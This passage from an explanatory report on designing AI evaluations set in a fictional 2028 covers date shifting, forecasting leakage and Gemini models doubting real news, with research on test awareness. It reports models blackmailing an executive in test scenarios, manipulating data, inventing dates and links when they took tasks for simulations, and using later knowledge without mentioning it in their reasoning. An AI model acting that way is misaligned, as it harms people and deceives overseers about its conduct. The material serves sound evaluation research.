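If every date moves forward two years, a meeting on Tuesday 10 March 2026 falls on Friday 10 March 2028. Moving everything by exactly 104 weeks keeps the weekdays but puts the meeting on 7 March. It also moves a payroll run from the last day of March to the 28th, and Good Friday 2026 to 31 March 2028, two weeks before the real one. The next year with the same calendar as 2026 is 2037, when Easter also falls on the same date, but by then almost everything else in the record would be out of date.

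The dates of public events can't be changed. Shifting a December 2026 message about last month's midterm elections by two years would place it in December 2028, just after a presidential election. A simple program would also turn the lockdowns of 2020 into the lockdowns of 2022. The evaluator has to separate private dates, such as when the bookkeeper joined the firm, from public ones. Some sentences contain both, such as one saying she joined "just before the lockdowns", where only her start date can move.

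Moving a real conversation forward two years leaves its prices and software versions out of date. At 3% inflation a year, a $50 subscription would cost about $53. Multiplying every amount by 1.06 would give odd list prices and rounding errors in totals, and it would be wrong for anything fixed by contract. Tax thresholds follow their own rules, which matters a great deal in a payroll test. Every program in the office would also still be on its 2026 version, which is unrealistic even though one outdated program is normal.

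Changing the dates in a real conversation can break its signatures and identifiers. A digital signature on an email is a code computed from the signed content with the sender's secret key. If the signature covers the date, changing the date invalidates the signature, and the evaluator can't produce a new one without the key. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code, computes each change's identifier partly from its date and the previous change's identifier. Altering one date therefore alters that change's identifier and every later one, and any message that mentions an old identifier has to change too. Invoice numbers and file names may also contain the year.

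If the language model simulating the tools also handles signature checks, it can mark a forged signature as valid. But if the target can run the check on a real computer, it will find the forgery. Removing the signatures is probably safer, since many ordinary emails and code changes don't have any.

Even if every date were shifted correctly, the record would leave out two years of events. People in it would discuss the AI models, laws and celebrities of 2026 as current. The shifted record would therefore be a better test for a target that reacts to a stated date than for one that reacts to signs that the world has changed. Choosing short, private conversations with few links to public events would reduce these errors but also leave less evidence that the year is 2028.

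An evaluator could measure how visible the edits are by shifting records from early 2024 to early 2026 and asking a judge to compare them with real records from early 2026. A test set in 2028 can't be checked this way because no real records from 2028 exist yet.

### Keeping later facts out of a reconstructed past

Forecasting researchers have the reverse problem. To test a model without waiting years for the answers, they ask it about past events and try to give it only information from before the outcome. Their failures show how easily material from one period gets into another.

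The usual safeguard is a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested the filters on Google and DuckDuckGo with about 390 forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). They fetched roughly 100 pages per question and had a language model look for information from after the cutoff date. At least one page gave a major clue for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one revealed the answer outright for 41% and 55%, respectively.

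These leaks made a forecaster look far better than it was. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.24 with clean pages, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked most, the score fell to 0.11.

Some pages leaked later information because their owners had updated them. An article from 2016 contained none, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. The subtlest case was a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran from 1951 to 2025. It included no war, which effectively answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

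A test that takes place in an invented 2028 can include articles from 2026, because people will still read them then, but pages that should be current are a problem. A live news site might list "latest stories" from 2026, and a timeline that stops in 2026 would suggest that nothing has happened since. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching stored copies of web pages, but they didn't test this remedy. Even with stored copies, the evaluator would have to edit any page that is supposed to be up to date.

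Later knowledge can also affect which pages a search returns. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. The results were largely about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. An evaluator's own search tool could have a similar flaw. If a vague search for "office news" returns the payroll announcement first every time, the target may work out what the test is about.

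The choice of questions can also give away answers. If researchers in 2025 reuse the 2021 question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer "no" without forecasting, because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026. The same paper found shortcuts of this kind in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another.

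### Telling a model to forget

Clean search results can't remove what a model has already learned, so some researchers tell it to ignore anything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 470 forecasting questions. Some questions had resolved before every model's cutoff and the others after. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the models had complied, they would have done about equally well on both groups, as human forecasters did.

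The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. A comparison of two models suggests the rest came from remembered outcomes. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. Those questions resolved before DeepSeek's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, and the two models did about equally well on questions whose outcomes neither could have known.

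Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. Models trained specifically to reason had a larger remaining advantage than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no explicit reference to later facts. Like GPT-5 in the test by Qian and colleagues, they seem to have kept using later facts without mentioning them.

The target's training data may already include the original events behind a shifted record. If the target learned in training that a product came out in February 2026, moving the announcement to February 2028 creates a contradiction. Telling the target to forget the real date probably won't remove the contradiction, and reading its reasoning would be a poor way to check whether the instruction had worked. The evaluator should therefore shift only records from after the target's training cutoff.

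## Gemini 3 and true documents that the model took for fabrications

A model can disbelieve even a real, unaltered record. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 dismissed genuine news as fabricated, and in February 2026 it still described the real world as a simulation in its reasoning. Unlike gpt-5-mini in the vending test, Gemini 3 had no conflicting dates to notice.

### A model that insisted it was 2024

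Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the model kept answering that it was still 2024, the last year its pre-training data covered. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google search results, it answered that he was trying to trick it and listed supposed signs that AI had produced them.

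Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised. The screenshots contained the same kind of information as the live search, so the source seems to have mattered more than the content. A user can forge a screenshot much more easily than live search results. This fits the finding by Slocum and colleagues that invented facts have the strongest effect when they appear as search results.

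Gemini 2.5 had similar trouble. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user says he shared a picture from a security camera and the model replied that the year was wrong. He played along and eventually convinced it that he was sending information back from 2025, but it still placed itself in April 2024. A target can therefore accept information from a later date while still believing that date is in the future. In the payroll test, the evaluator should check whether the target accepts both the information and the date, since a target that quotes the new price of $56 may still think it is 2026.

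A model can also reject a date without suspecting that anyone faked it. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul describes showing Gemini a picture of a log from 2026, and the model assumed the log had a bug. If a target model treats the dates in a fabricated 2028 as bugs, it hasn't detected the test, but it also hasn't accepted the dates as evidence that time has passed.

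### The grounds it gave

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, quotes Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning as it answered several ordinary questions. The model had search turned on, and the results were real.

- Kaufman asked who leads the Department of War. The model's reasoning said the results suggested "alternate reality or satire", because they had dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president.
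- When he asked which language models were at the frontier, the reasoning called GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 "fictional projections". Kaufman was using GPT-5.2 at work.
- A question about the vice president hosting a talk show led the model to conclude that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it was being tested.

These grounds are all unexpected details, and none is a contradiction. An accurate account of 2028 would contain many more such details. For example, a list of that year's leading AI models might not include any name from the target's training data.

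In the third example, the model also counted the date in its prompt as evidence of a test, although the date was correct. If a model is sure that the year is 2024, a prompt dated 2026 can look like part of a setup. An evaluator who writes "March 2028" at the top of a prompt may get the same reaction even if every document matches that date.

Gemini's answers gave little sign that it doubted the news. It correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the Department of War, and Kaufman found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. For the talk-show question, it planned to treat the search results as "current reality" and add a disclaimer only if necessary.

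Google's advice for a related problem wouldn't help an evaluator much. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a hypothetical scenario contradicts real facts. It recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth. This might make the target use the right payroll price, but few real offices would give their assistant that instruction. The suggested wording also tells the model to treat anything outside the context as untrue, which would rule out the real history that a fabricated 2028 depends on.

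### Where the disbelief came from

Experiments by Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggest that Gemini 3's lack of knowledge about 2026 was not enough to cause its doubts about that year.

The experiments concern supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer trains a model to imitate example responses, often written by another model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* had already compared released Gemini models with versions that had only gone through pre-training and SFT. Both groups scored similarly on a range of safety tests, so later training seemed to matter less than the team had expected.

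Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, investigates the source of three of Gemini's unusual traits, including its disbelief about dates. The team measured this disbelief with 800 prompts that asked a model to summarise documents dated 2026. A judge model counted how often the response or the reasoning behind it expressed doubt that the year was 2026. The post doesn't specify whether the documents were real, but the doubt was mistaken either way, because it was 2026.

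The team fine-tuned several copies of a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained. Every copy got the same 10,000 prompts, taken from the training data of an open model called Olmo 3, but the responses came from different sources. One copy learned from responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, another from Kimi K2.5 and another from GLM 5.1. A fourth learned from the responses that Olmo's developers had used, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

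The copy trained on Gemini's responses doubted the date, and the trait did not persist in the other copies. All the copies had the same pre-training, and therefore the same initial knowledge of 2026, so the difference must have come mostly from the example responses. When the researchers mixed Gemini's responses with Olmo's at random, disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

They then looked at the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's response or Olmo's mentioned a date, about 7% of the total. They tried swapping the responses to these prompts and removing the prompts altogether:

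| The 734 prompts with date mentions | All other prompts | Disbelief about dates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Appears |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Does not appear |
| Removed | Gemini's responses | Remains |

Surprisingly, deleting every training example that touches on dates had almost no effect on the disbelief (last row). The remaining responses apparently contained no dates, yet the model trained on them still doubted that it was 2026. Replacing the 734 responses did work, presumably because the model then had examples of how to deal with dates properly.

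Google DeepMind doesn't know exactly how the trait gets through the filter. The remaining responses may contain milder forms of it. The model may also learn from them what sort of assistant it is meant to be, then fill in the missing behaviour to match. Models that start from the same weights can pass on arbitrary traits through unrelated data, but the team considers that explanation unlikely here because the disbelief passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which start from different weights.

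An evaluator with access to the training process could use the swap to make a target that accepts dates more readily. But the resulting model might also differ in other ways that matter to the test. Almost every swap the researchers tried also changed how often the model resorted to blackmail in another test.

Google DeepMind found the same disbelief in Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a higher rate than in the copies trained on its responses. Brief searches in December 2026 found no reports of it in Gemini 3.5 or Gemini 4, so Google may have fixed the problem, or people may have stopped writing about it.

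The tendency to doubt dates may not be unique to Google's models either. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader describes a quick test of two models from Google's open Gemma family and one Qwen model from Alibaba. The Gemma models doubted dates, but not much more than Qwen did. An evaluator should therefore measure this tendency in each target model rather than assume only Gemini has the problem.

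### Real documents as a control

Gemini 3 took true documents for fabrications even though the real world doesn't contradict itself. So if a target says that a fabricated 2028 is fake, this alone doesn't show that the evaluator made a mistake. The target might have reacted the same way to a perfect fabrication, or to real documents in 2028.

Testers can give the same model real documents from after its cutoff and compare how often it doubts those with how often it doubts invented ones. The real and invented documents should cover similar subjects, reach the model through the same tools and come with the same task. Zhang and Stadie's study of planted articles included a comparison of this kind, and the models doubted many of the genuine passages too.

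One complication is that the real documents can't be from 2028. If the target doubts invented news from 2028 more than real news from 2026, the reason could be either the fabrication or the two extra years. A third set, of invented documents dated 2026, can separate the two. The following rates are invented for illustration:

| Documents | Runs in which the target voices doubt |
|---|---|
| Real, from before the cutoff | 2% |
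| Real, from 2026 | 30% |
| Invented, dated 2026 | 36% |
| Invented, dated 2028 | 45% |

The first row measures background suspicion, plus any mistakes by the judge that reads the transcripts. Google DeepMind ran its own judges on 50,000 real user prompts and warned that many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms.

The next 28 points come from showing the target a real year it knows nothing about. Only the six points between the second and third rows come from the documents being invented, whether through contradictions, a generated style or repeated names like Sarah Chen. The last nine points come from moving to 2028, either because a later year is harder to believe or because it gave the evaluator more chances to make mistakes. In this example, even flawless documents from 2026 would leave the target doubtful in 30% of runs.

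A six-point gap is hard to measure. With 200 runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about −3 to +15 points, so the invented documents might be no worse than the real ones. With 1,000 runs of each, it narrows to about 2 to 10 points. These figures assume independent runs, so the evaluator should use many different documents instead of repeating the same few.

Gemini 3 would be a poor choice for checking whether a fabricated world looks real, because it doubts real documents almost as often as invented ones. If it doubts real documents in 30% of runs and invented ones in 36%, a single expression of doubt raises the odds that the documents are invented by a factor of only 1.2. A model that doubted real documents in 1% of runs and invented ones in 7% would have the same six-point gap, but each doubt would raise the odds by a factor of seven.

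The target's stated reasons for suspicion can also help the evaluator find errors. If the reason is that an invoice is for $55 when the supplier announced $56, the evaluator can check the world state and fix the error. If the reason is that the news is surprising, there may be nothing to fix. The evaluator has to check each reason before acting on it, because Karpathy's model also identified "signs" of AI generation in genuine material.

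The evaluator should aim for invented documents that raise no more doubt than real ones would. The evaluator needn't also try to remove the 30%, since a model that doubts real news now will probably still do so in 2028.

### How different suspicions changed behaviour

In one of Kaufman's examples, Gemini took the situation for a test, and in others for satire, a fictional setting or a forecasting exercise. The difference matters because the model's behaviour depends on what it takes the situation to be.

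Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examines Gemini's behaviour in three sets of tests that give it a chance to act unethically. The first set has 400 runs of 40 office-style tasks, such as completing a clinic's patient records before an audit when some of the data is missing. In another 60 runs, the model had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, but could also open the file containing the answer. The remaining 100 runs used a story in which an AI learns that an executive is about to delete it and is also having an affair, which makes blackmail possible.

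A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and rated how clearly Gemini treated the situation as not being what it seemed. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in the runs where this was clear as it did across all runs. Within those runs, though, it behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it had a puzzle to solve or a simulation to play along with.

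In one blackmail run, the model's reasoning described the story as a "classic puzzle setup" whose solution was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle", the executive. In another run, it considered making up some dates "since this is a simulation". Something similar may have happened in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, where a user reported that the model had supplied links that didn't work. When the user asked about them, the model explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. This is only suggestive, because models also make up links for other reasons.

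In one run, Gemini identified "a classic AI ethics test" but also admired "an incredibly clever puzzle", and it manipulated the data anyway. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say the main finding is that Gemini treated the tests as checks of its strategic ability rather than its alignment.

Google DeepMind describes this only as a correlation, because the researchers didn't change what Gemini believed and test the effect on its behaviour. A model already inclined to blackmail someone might describe the situation as a puzzle to justify it. The researchers doubt this, because the tests grade actions and Gemini gains nothing by offering such a reason. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, telling models the right or wrong purpose of a test changed their scores, which also suggests that such beliefs can affect behaviour directly.

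For a date test, the danger is that a fabricated 2028 changes what the target thinks is going on, and that this changes its behaviour without any hidden response to the date. Suppose that a target misbehaves in 10% of runs when it takes the situation as real, 2% when it suspects a safety test and 25% when it sees a puzzle or simulation. These numbers are invented too, and the target has no date-dependent behaviour at all:

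| Version of the test | Takes it as real | Suspects a safety test | Sees a puzzle or simulation | Overall misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set in 2026 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10.7% |
| Set in 2028, and seems like a simulation | 40% | 10% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Set in 2028, and seems like a safety test | 40% | 50% | 10% | 7.5% |

In the second row, the evaluator would see misbehaviour rise by more than half and might report a hidden trigger that doesn't exist. In the third row, the model would seem to become safer in 2028.

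A real trigger could also go unnoticed. Suppose the target does misbehave more in 2028, in 18% of runs instead of 10%, but only when it believes the date. If the test seems like a safety test, as in the third row, the overall rate is 0.4 × 18% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.1 × 25% = 10.7%, the same as in 2026.

The evaluator can reduce this problem by sorting the runs by what the target thought was happening, as Google DeepMind did, and comparing only those in which it took the situation as real. In the last example, this would reveal the rise from 10% to 18%. But this requires access to the target's full reasoning, which outside evaluators of commercial models often don't have. The researchers used this judge only on Gemini, because they could see only summaries of Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.4's reasoning.

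Sorting the runs also depends on the target model writing down its suspicions. Many of Gemini's runs contained only faint signs of doubt about the situation, and the researchers couldn't always tell role-play from ordinary thinking about how to answer. So some runs that look sincere will include hidden doubts, which could affect the results in either direction.

An evaluator who can modify the target's activations can also suppress its awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind points out that this is more useful after good behaviour than after bad. If a target that behaved well in the 2028 scenario misbehaves once the awareness is suppressed, that is worth reporting, even though the modification itself might be the cause. Good behaviour from a target that had misbehaved because it took the scenario for a puzzle is only weak evidence of safety, since it might still misbehave on other occasions.
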